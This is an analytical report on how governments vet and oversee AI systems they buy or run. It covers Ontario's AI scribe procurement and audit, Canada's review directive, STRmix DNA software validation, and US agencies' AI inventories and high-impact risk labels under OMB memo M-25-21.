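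Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal rule that took effect in 2019, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. For all but the lowest level, the department must obtain a peer review before launch and publish either the review or a plain-language summary. The reviewer can be a contractor or an expert from government, a university or a non-governmental organisation. Review before launch helps because the department can change a system more easily when nobody depends on it yet. Publication also helps because other experts can criticise a lenient review, although a summary may leave out the details they need to do so.

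The department chooses the reviewer, much as a plant in Gujarat chose its auditor, and the reviewer can only advise. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for the directive, could instead pick reviewers at random from a list, pay them from a common fund, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. But so few qualified people are available that the same reviewers might be picked repeatedly, and some of them may have helped build the systems under review.

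## What happens when officials accept a vendor's own evidence?

Canada's federal directive at least requires someone to review a risky system before launch. Many agencies buy AI on weaker evidence, relying on self-attestation, in which a vendor states that its product meets a requirement and the agency accepts this without independent proof. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes one such purchase, including the points available for each criterion.

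### How Ontario approved 20 AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. Ontario's Ministry of Health partly funded a programme to spread these tools. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. The list took effect in April 2025, but clinicians can still buy from other vendors.

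Bidders first had to attest that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those who did moved to a second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points. Bidders needed 371 points for approval, and 20 were approved.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
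| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Outside audit report on security | 20 | 7 |
| Accepting the province's contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |

Presence in Ontario therefore carried 30% of the score, accuracy 4% and bias controls 2%. No criterion had a minimum score of its own. A vendor could score zero on system security, accuracy and bias controls and still have

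$$530 - 63 - 20 - 10 = 437$$

points within reach, 66 more than it needed. If it also sent in no assessments and no outside audit report, it could still reach 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario had no such leeway. Without those 159 points it could score at most 371, so it had to be perfect on everything else.

The approved vendors scored higher than the rules required, averaging 45 out of 63 for system security. But they averaged only 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and 10 out of 30 for the assessments and audit reports that would have supported their security claims.

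### A test with two recordings

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder recordings of the same two simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems, without the evaluators watching, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then read the notes.

All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Nine invented content that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

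Two recordings are enough to reveal a bad system but far too few to show that a system is good. A scribe that handled both perfectly could still get up to 78% of consultations wrong, at 95% confidence, by the calculation an auditor would use for a sample of files.

The vendors could also have run each recording many times and sent in the best note. If a scribe had a 20% chance of producing a clean note, ten attempts would give it an 89% chance of producing at least one. The Auditor General found no proof that any vendor did this, but the test could not rule it out. If some did, their scribes usually perform even worse than the results show.

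Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose while officials were reviewing the scribes, "not in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. No patient was involved, but the test was meant to predict how the scribes would perform with patients, and the province then approved the same products. The audit contains no error rates from real consultations, where the scribes might do better or worse.

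105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that Crawford also said practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review them, but the approval process didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had. Even a careful doctor may find a missing detail harder to catch than a wrong drug, because she has to remember something that isn't on the screen.

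### What a vendor's signature is worth

All 20 vendors declared that they kept the necessary security documents. Eleven of them submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. (Bidders could give a timeline for supplying documents later.)

When an audit report did arrive, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether the outside auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the controls an AI system needs. A vendor could pass with a clean report on its office network that left out how its model handles patients' recordings. Evaluators also accepted vendors' statements that patient data stayed in Canada. For bias, they asked vendors to describe their processes but not to supply test results, even though an AI scribe may mistranscribe a patient with an unfamiliar accent.

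A vendor's signed claim of compliance is weak evidence because a vendor that doesn't comply can sign as easily as one that does. In a made-up example, 70 of 100 bidders meet a security requirement, and all 70 sign. If 24 of the other 30 also sign, only 74% of the signers comply, hardly better than the 70% among all bidders. If the agency instead requires an outside report, and 63 of the compliant bidders can produce one but only three of the others can, about 95% of the bidders with reports comply. But the agency loses seven compliant vendors, perhaps small firms that couldn't afford the report.

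A vendor's self-attestation has some legal value because a false statement may give the agency grounds to cancel a contract, but someone first has to discover that the statement is false.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, consider the reliance on vendors' claims more important than the invented content that made the headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they point out that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for privacy and secure storage. A doctor who trusts that approval has less reason to check for herself, so she can end up worse informed than if she had known that nobody had verified the claims.

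Still, the alternative to a weak list may be no list. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital and sent notes containing patients' information to current and former staff. That breach is not evidence against the approved vendors, but it shows why a province would want to steer clinicians towards products it has examined.

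### A face-matching test on 214 people

Officials lacked evidence in the scribe purchase. In another case in the same audit, they had a report in which the vendor acknowledged the report's weakness, and they did nothing about it.

Ontario's Document Verification Service will let people prove their identity online. They will take a live video of themselves, and software will compare it with their identity document. The province expects people to eventually use the service to access programs such as social assistance. Ontario's AI directive requires testing on representative data, but the vendor's 2022 test covered 214 people, a group the vendor described in its report as "too small" and not diverse enough. A second test, of whether the software could detect fakes, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

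The ministry in charge of the service did not challenge either report. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan to run more representative tests or to monitor bias after launch.

In a sample of 214 people, a group that makes up 5% has only about 11 members. Even if the software accepted all 11, its true rate of wrongly rejecting people in that group could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The vendor had disclosed this problem, so the ministry was at fault. An agency can miss problems that a vendor discloses if nobody is assigned to review the evidence critically.

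The ministry has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse user testing, and that people can prove their identity in person instead. It also cited a new approach that grounds AI systems in approved data sources. It's hard to see how that would improve face matching, though it might help a chatbot give correct answers. The Auditor General had not verified any of the ministry's claims when she published her report.

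### What the agencies agreed to do

The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. Supply Ontario accepted four of its five and partly accepted the other, which asked it to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future AI purchases and to set minimum scores for them. It agreed to the minimum scores but refused to change the weights, saying that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. This is a poor defence, because vendors passed the mandatory stage by attesting that they complied.

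However, Supply Ontario accepted the more useful half of the recommendation, which was to set minimum scores. A vendor could lose 159 points and still pass, so a zero on accuracy would guarantee failure only if accuracy were worth at least 160 points, eight times its present weight. A minimum score for accuracy would exclude that vendor whatever the weight. It is still unclear which criteria will get a minimum, since Supply Ontario mentioned security and privacy in its reply but not accuracy or bias.

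Some of the other acceptances are weaker than the recommendations. The Auditor General asked for mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to "consider" them. She also asked it to make vendors build in a step where clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note, but it said only that it would explore with vendors whether that is feasible in future purchases. It will require bias test results from vendors, which are better than a description of their processes but are still the vendor's own evidence. None of these replies includes a date.

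Most of the changes would also apply only to future purchases. For the scribes already on the list, the firmest commitment is that current contracts now require an outside security report every year. The Auditor General did not recommend retesting the 20 systems, even though all of them had made errors.

The AI audit has received little follow-up so far. On 25 May 2026, the legislature's public accounts committee chose three of the Auditor General's other 2026 audits for review, on special education, truck driver licensing and family support enforcement, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). The Legislative Assembly lists the AI audit on the agenda for a closed briefing that day. The committee normally requests status updates on every audit, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Report on the Standing Committee on Public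 Accounts* (2025), so the agencies may still have to report on their progress.

The government says it has already acted on some recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting of health-sector executives and officials. The Auditor General will check after two years and again after five. Two years is a long time for this technology, and participants at the meeting stressed that the scribes may have changed since the summer of 2025. If they have, the vendors may have fixed the errors, but the evidence on which the province approved the scribes is out of date.

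A national programme in Canada has shown that stricter checks are practical. Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health, offered one-year AI scribe licences to up to 10,000 clinicians, and its outside advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. The programme has since supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians found the scribes valuable and roughly three quarters reported saving time. Those benefits are a good reason to buy scribes, but the figures don't measure how often the notes are wrong. If 1% of the notes from those encounters listed a wrong drug, more than 115,000 notes would contain that error.

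### DNA software that passes its validation

Crime laboratories, unlike Supply Ontario, have to test their software themselves before they use it. For a DNA mixture, probabilistic genotyping software calculates a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{DNA results} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA results} \mid \text{an unknown person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it isn't. The developer tests the software first, and each laboratory then validates it with its own equipment and staff. This second round should check the vendor's evidence.

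The validation reports that Jin and colleagues examined were all for a program called STRmix, and they suggest that the vendor sometimes helped to write them. Colorado's report begins with a memo stating that ESR, one of STRmix's developers, had submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright also appears on one of New York City's reports. The US standard for these validations, ASB 018, doesn't clearly say who must do the testing. If the developer's staff made judgements that the laboratory's analysts would normally make, the results may not hold when those analysts use the program.

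The standard also lets a laboratory comply with very little testing. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and precision and to "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, but sets no minimum for either.

| What the standard requires | What laboratories did | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Address accuracy | All five reports tested it only on samples from one person | Accuracy on simple two-person mixtures, which the standard also considers suitable |
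| Address precision, meaning how much repeat runs differ | Maryland used a single four-person sample | How much results vary for other mixtures |
| Include samples that represent casework | New York, in one report, artificially degraded one single-person sample | Whether degraded DNA leads to false matches |
| Consider errors in the estimated number of people | Palm Beach and Maryland changed the number and watched the ratio rise or fall | How often such errors produce a wrong answer |

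The last row matters most for the courts, since New York's analysts underestimated the number in 62.5% of the five-person mixtures in one test. Suppose the software gives the right answer 98% of the time when the number is right and 80% of the time when it is too low. (Both percentages are invented.) For mixtures like New York's, the laboratory would be right

$$0.375 \times 98\% + 0.625 \times 80\% \approx 87\%$$

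of the time. A laboratory that gave the software the true number in every test would report 98%. Its report could be honest and comply with the standard, yet nobody in court would learn about the 87%.

Laboratories also judged their results without first setting a pass mark. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly linked as many as 1.3% of non-contributors to a mixture (false positives) and missed as many as 16% of true contributors (false negatives). It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had never stated in its report what it expected. A defence lawyer might well consider 1.3% too high. One of New York's reports described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

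None of this proves that STRmix is unreliable, since it may perform well on the samples that nobody tested. STRmix's developers say that 91 US laboratories use it, and the validations that Jin and colleagues couldn't examine may be better or worse than the ones they examined. Two of the paper's five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. Their experience helped them spot weak tests, but may also have influenced which weaknesses they looked for.

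There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, because a small county laboratory and New York City's laboratory receive different samples. Jin and colleagues accept this and don't ask for one national pass mark. They want each laboratory to state in advance which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept. Each laboratory could then set limits that suit its work, and an outsider could tell whether the software had failed to meet them.

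### What a competent buyer would ask for

A competent buyer of an AI scribe would set minimum scores for accuracy, security and bias, and reject any vendor that missed one, however well it did on the others. It would also define which errors count. Recording the wrong drug is more serious than writing a clumsy sentence, so it should have its own limit.

The buyer would then run the test itself, on data the vendor has never seen. US government guidance from April 2025 already recommends this. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies that evaluate AI independently should use data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles the data in real use. Ontario might play each scribe 300 recorded consultations, with a range of accents and medical problems, while evaluators watch. A scribe that made no serious error in all 300 would probably have a serious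 error rate below about 1%. Twenty vendors would produce 6,000 notes, and at ten minutes a note, clinicians would need 1,000 hours to read them, or about six months of one person's full-time work. The buyer could reduce that by dropping any scribe that got several drugs wrong in the first 20 recordings.

Finally, the buyer needs the right to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Palm Beach's laboratory shows why, because it relied partly on its precision tests of an older version of STRmix when it validated a newer one. The US General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, runs new versions of chat models through the same set of tests, partly to see whether the new versions justify their often much higher prices.

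An agency's right to require testing has to be in the contract from the start, especially if the agency will depend on the supplier later. To save time, the US disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to buy AI that drafts plans for reducing disaster damage. GAO found that FEMA couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Officials running Maven, a military program that uses AI to analyse images, learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They wrote stricter requirements into later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

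All of this takes staff who can design a test and effectively challenge a vendor's results. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical experts. Supply Ontario may soon face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Raza and Spithoff report that its next major health project is a province-wide system for primary care records. The tender will be an early chance to see whether Supply Ontario sets minimum scores and requires live demonstrations.

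## Do agencies declare and review their riskiest systems?

Auditors usually choose which AI systems to examine from a list that the agency supplies, so they rarely audit a system the agency never declared, even if the vendor's evidence for it was weak. In the United States, this list is the AI inventory that federal law requires most agencies to publish. Agencies also label each entry by risk, and the label determines which safeguards the system must have. A risky system can therefore also escape review if the agency gives it too low a label.

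### Systems missing from the list

The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to publish the required inventories from 2021 to 2024. Hansen (2026) reports that SBA officials partly blamed a belief that they had no qualifying AI, although at least one reportable system was in use. In 2024 the agency kept an internal inventory but didn't release it. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials couldn't determine why, citing missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

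The SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses at an early stage. Six months later its inspector general noted that the list omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company. If that is right, the pilot may have begun too late for an inventory that covered 2025. The SBA would then have done nothing wrong by leaving it out, but because the list is yearly, the public would still have gone months without knowing about the pilot.

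The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published its inventory every year, but its inspector general couldn't confirm that the list was complete. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) explains that the department compiles it solely by asking the people in charge of AI systems to report them once a year. The 2024 inventory listed 82 systems in operation. Of these, 73 had started running without the security authorisation that USDA requires for every IT system, and were also missing from its security database. Because the database lacked most of the declared systems, USDA couldn't have relied on it to find undeclared ones.

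An auditor can estimate how many systems an inventory misses by comparing it with a list from another source, such as contracts. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.) Suppose a search of USDA's contracts turned up 30 AI systems, and 24 of them were among the 82 in the inventory. If the inventory caught 80% of the systems on an independent list, it probably caught about 80% of all systems, so the total would be

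$$N \approx \frac{82 \times 30}{24} \approx 103$$

and about 20 systems would be undeclared. The true number would be higher if the same systems tend to escape both lists. A free chatbot that an employee uses without telling anyone would escape both.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, found systems of this kind at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases but had left them out of its inventory. The inventory held 126 uses in June 2025. The public could see only 61 of them, because the other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. FedScoop also counted 61 IRS entries in the Treasury Department's public inventory.

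Declaring a system doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. The IRS's policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) adds that the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks on its high-impact models. Staff cuts probably contribute to these problems. One IRS research group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time.

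Other countries' registers have gaps too. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the central government had entered only 5% of its AI systems in the public algorithm register. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, covering 409 systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all the entries and found that they emphasise technical descriptions and efficiency. They give much less information about how much discretion officials keep, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain outputs. An auditor could use the register to find a system but would learn little from it about where the system might fail.

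According to Das and colleagues, departments use 86% of the Canadian systems internally, but an internal tool can still affect the public. Only DWP's staff use its fraud model, for example, yet the model delays payments to claimants. Das and colleagues studied the register's disclosures and did not audit the systems, so the missing details don't prove that Canadian officials lack training or discretion.

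### The federal test for high-impact AI

The main US rule on risky government AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. OMB is the White House office that oversees the budgets and management of federal agencies. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give the memo its title, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

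- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

Under the memo, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI are high-impact, including face recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, detection of fraud against government services, and screening of job applicants. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency can avoid the presumption by denying that its system serves that role, which in most cases is the only point in dispute.

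High-impact systems must follow seven minimum practices. Several of them leave a lot to the agency's judgement.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in the real world and plan how to reduce risks | If it has no access to the model, it may give test data to the vendor and accept the results |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs, effects on rights and dates for reassessment, and obtain an independent review | Who reviews the assessment and who accepts the risk |
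| Monitoring | Keep testing for harm and for changes in the system or its use | How far testing and human review are feasible |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe, meaning a way to limit serious harm if the system goes wrong | Whether a fail-safe is practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When an appeal is appropriate |
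| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use their comments | When feedback is appropriate |

If an agency chooses to send test data to the vendor, the vendor could submit the best of many attempts, a weakness shared by Ontario's scribe test. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB recommends that agencies make sure vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data, but that doesn't solve this problem.

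The independent review is the closest thing to an audit in M-25-21. Someone who works for the agency but did not help develop the system reads the impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who will sign to accept the risk. However, the reviewer cannot block the system, and the memo doesn't require the official to answer the comments or anyone outside the agency to check the result. OMB also encourages agencies to give the decision to an official accountable for the system's mission. In a benefits agency, that could be the manager who has to meet the savings target.

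Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all seven practices for every high-impact use. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it, unless it could rely on one of three exceptions:

- *A waiver.* The agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.
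- *A pilot.* The seven practices are not mandatory for a trial of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified. The agency should still follow them where practicable, and let people opt out where possible.
- *A lower label.* If a use falls into a presumed category, an official can notify the chief AI officer in writing that it does not meet the definition of high-impact.

A lower label is the easiest of these to maintain because it removes all seven duties at once and doesn't need yearly renewal. The agency should publish a summary of its reasons, as with a waiver. The chief AI officer can overrule a lower label at any time, but is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The same officer maintains the inventory, oversees compliance and grants waivers.

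The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The Department of Defense doesn't have to list its individual uses, so outsiders can't tell from an inventory whether its high-impact systems comply.

### What the 2025 inventory counted

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 contains about 3,600 uses, but news reports and researchers disagree about how fast the number grew and how many agencies contributed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* give these figures:

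| | Brookings | GovExec |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2025 | More than 3,600 | 3,611 |
| Uses in 2024 | About 2,130 (implied by its percentages) | 1,757 |
| Growth | 69% | 105% |
| Agencies in 2025 | 41 | 56 |

GovExec and Brookings disagree about growth only because their figures for 2024 differ. GovExec's lower figure may be an early count that left out late submissions. Their counts of agencies also differ, possibly because GovExec counts "submitting agencies", which could include some that reported having no AI, while Brookings counts agencies that documented uses. Neither source explains either difference.

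Neither growth rate measures how much more AI the government was using. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, growth from Brookings' starting point falls from 69% to about 51%. Agencies also differ in what they count as one use. Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally several times, while others did not list them.

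The inventory labels 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of them. In 2024, agencies flagged 16.5% of uses under President Biden's broader test of whether AI "significantly influenced" an outcome. NASA's research projects account for some of the decline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. The 32 include nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement, among them software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, though the memo's definition requires only that it be *a* principal basis.

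Brookings' most worrying finding is that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some of these systems may still have had safeguards. A system with six complete entries and one marked "in process" counts among the 85%, and an agency may have tested a system without recording it. The figure also describes the 2025 inventory, which most agencies had compiled before the April deadline. But an agency that lists a deployed system's assessment as unfinished can hardly claim to have assessed the system properly.

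### What agencies did by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. The VA completed nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA also removed uses that did not meet the requirements, and a spokesperson said its one remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But NASA's inventory listed the monitoring procedures for that use as in progress and its independent review as incomplete.

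Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed it from a system for managing records, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be sensible, since an office assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But OMB's test depends on what a tool does, so the same assistant would probably qualify as high-impact if staff used it to decide who gets a grant.

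Hardly any agency used a waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the independent review, although it didn't need a waiver because it had labelled the tool not high-impact. By comparison, agencies listed 110 uses in the combined inventory as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The difference could arise because a lower label is easier to obtain and maintain than a waiver, or because OMB's presumed categories are too broad. The inventory alone isn't enough to tell which.

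A few agencies admitted they hadn't finished. The State Department retired one high-impact use, but the other two had no information about an appeal process. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements, and the agency described its checks as "underway". USDA's inspector general recorded that the department had missed the deadline. Earlier, the inspectors had picked eight USDA systems that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the assessments, but the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors chose these eight deliberately, the results can't show how common the problem was among all 82 systems, but these were the ones where a missing review mattered most.

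The inspector general concluded that these failures occurred because USDA had put adopting AI ahead of governing and securing it. The department agreed with the finding and promised to require an impact assessment for every AI use by September 2026. It also promised a checklist for all IT purchases that requires staff to confirm they have entered any AI in the inventory and determined its impact. The checklist should catch AI that USDA buys, but not AI that its staff build themselves or use for free.

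Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said the shutdown was no excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under Biden.

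### Homeland Security from January to July 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses AI to decide whom to stop, search and investigate, so how it labels those uses matters more than at most agencies. Its January inventory listed 205 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS labelled 51 of them high-impact and 108 not high-impact. The other 46 fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but DHS determined that they weren't. Those 46 are about four in ten of all such determinations across the government.

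One of them was ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people for deportation. It uses generative AI to extract information from records such as criminal histories and warrants. DHS argued that the tool's outputs are only "normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any decision. An address may not determine whether ICE can legally arrest someone, but a wrong one could send officers to the wrong person's home.

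DHS did label its best-known tool high-impact. Mobile Fortify is an app with which agents photograph a person in the street and compare the face with government records. It can also match fingerprints. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used it since May 2025, yet in January 2026 ICE's entry still showed most of the safeguards as unfinished:

- ICE had not completed the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts.
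- It was still developing procedures to detect security problems and violations of privacy or civil liberties.
- It had no fail-safe to limit serious harm.
- People whom the app misidentified had no established way to appeal.

OMB's rule allowed this until April because agencies had a year to make existing systems comply. After that, ICE had to finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using the app. DHS posted nothing in April and kept the app in use. Its new inventory, published in July, filled in most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The article doesn't report on Mobile Fortify separately, so it doesn't show whether or when ICE completed all four items above. Even if ICE did, agents had used the app on people for at least eight months before anyone finished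 assessing its possible effects on them.

The July inventory also contained several changes that are harder to explain.

| System | Change between January and July | DHS's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | From high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", with the safeguard entries erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, with face recognition for visa checks | Same downgrade | It works as a search function and is not a principal basis for decisions |
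| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | From deployed back to pilot, with the safeguard entries removed | None |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool at airport security | Raised to high-impact, with information on safeguards added | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation (ICE) | From pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None reported |

CBP's change to the identity system worries Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology more than any other change. He said, "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." CBP may have had a good reason for the lower label, but M-25-21 requires agencies to publish the justification for such a determination. The memo contains no instruction to remove what they have already published about safeguards. An auditor could still have used the January entries in July if they were accurate when published.

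The licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025. Under M-25-21, a tool counts as a pilot only if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The change would be legitimate if ICE had shrunk the program to a trial, but if ICE had changed only the word in the inventory, the tool would have escaped the minimum practices without becoming any safer. Every safeguard entry that ICE removed had been marked "in-progress", so the public could at least see that the work wasn't done.

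ICE used the translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. A mistranslated answer can damage someone's case, but a lawyer who checked the January inventory would have thought the tool was not yet in use.

DHS also retired four uses, three of them high-impact. The most important was the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since February 2019. It rated people living in the community during their immigration cases from one to five on their risk of absconding. The other two high-impact uses were a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water and an ICE tool that had scored job applicants' résumés since January 2026.

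The evidence that the deadline ended the Hurricane Score is weak. FedScoop reports no explanation from DHS, which did not respond to its questions. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, guessed that the tool hadn't helped ICE as intended. Retiring it also does not help people whom officials may have supervised more strictly because of a high score during those seven years. To help them, ICE would have to search its records for them and review their cases.

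### What the deadline achieved

On a favourable reading, agencies acted because the deadline carried a consequence. The VA, Labor, NASA and the State Department all withdrew or paused systems around April 2026, and several agencies published details about safeguards for the first time. The published entries also gave outsiders a basis for comparison. Bowman could point out CBP's erasures only because CBP had earlier been required to fill in the entries. The one DHS system that moved up to high-impact suggests that reviewing a system again can also make an agency stricter.

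On the less favourable reading, agencies judge their own compliance. An agency decides whether a system is high-impact, chooses the independent reviewer from its own staff, accepts the risk and reports that it has complied. OMB can demand the documents, but FedScoop's coverage describes no case in which OMB rejected a label or ordered an agency to stop using a system, though OMB may have done so privately. It is hard to tell from an inventory whether the VA's 90 completed entries reflect careful assessments or forms that someone filled in to meet a deadline.

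The rule also gives agencies an incentive to understate risk. An agency that admits an assessment is "in progress" attracts criticism and, after April 2026, should switch the system off. If it instead lowers the system's risk label, it can leave the safeguard entries blank and keep the system running, so an agency acting in good faith could look worse than one that isn't.

Both readings are partly right, but about different systems. The deadline seems to have worked best on systems agencies could easily do without, such as pilots and tools that had disappointed them. For tools an agency badly wants to keep, like Mobile Fortify, the duty to discontinue is much less credible while the agency itself has to enforce it. An inspector general could run a fair test by drawing 30 of the VA's 90 completed entries at random and asking for the test results, the reviewer's comments and the signature behind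 each. If all 30 had them, probably no more than about 10% of the 90 would lack them.

### When is AI "a principal basis" for a decision?

Most of the disputed labels depend on this phrase. It has a reasonable purpose, since without such a limit a spellchecker used in writing a benefit decision might need an impact assessment. But agencies apply it inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE labelled systems as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP, in the same department, labelled similar systems high-impact and noted that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Justice Department disagreed about what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which one labelled high-impact and the other did not. PATTERN predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release.

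The SBA's managers made a similar judgement about the unlisted fraud pilot, telling the inspector general that it was not high-impact even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 includes fraud detection among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. An investigation can be costly for a small firm, though the managers' best argument would be that a flag only starts an investigation and a person decides the outcome. The SBA has agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. It says the wider delays occurred because it spent the past year improving its computing infrastructure first.

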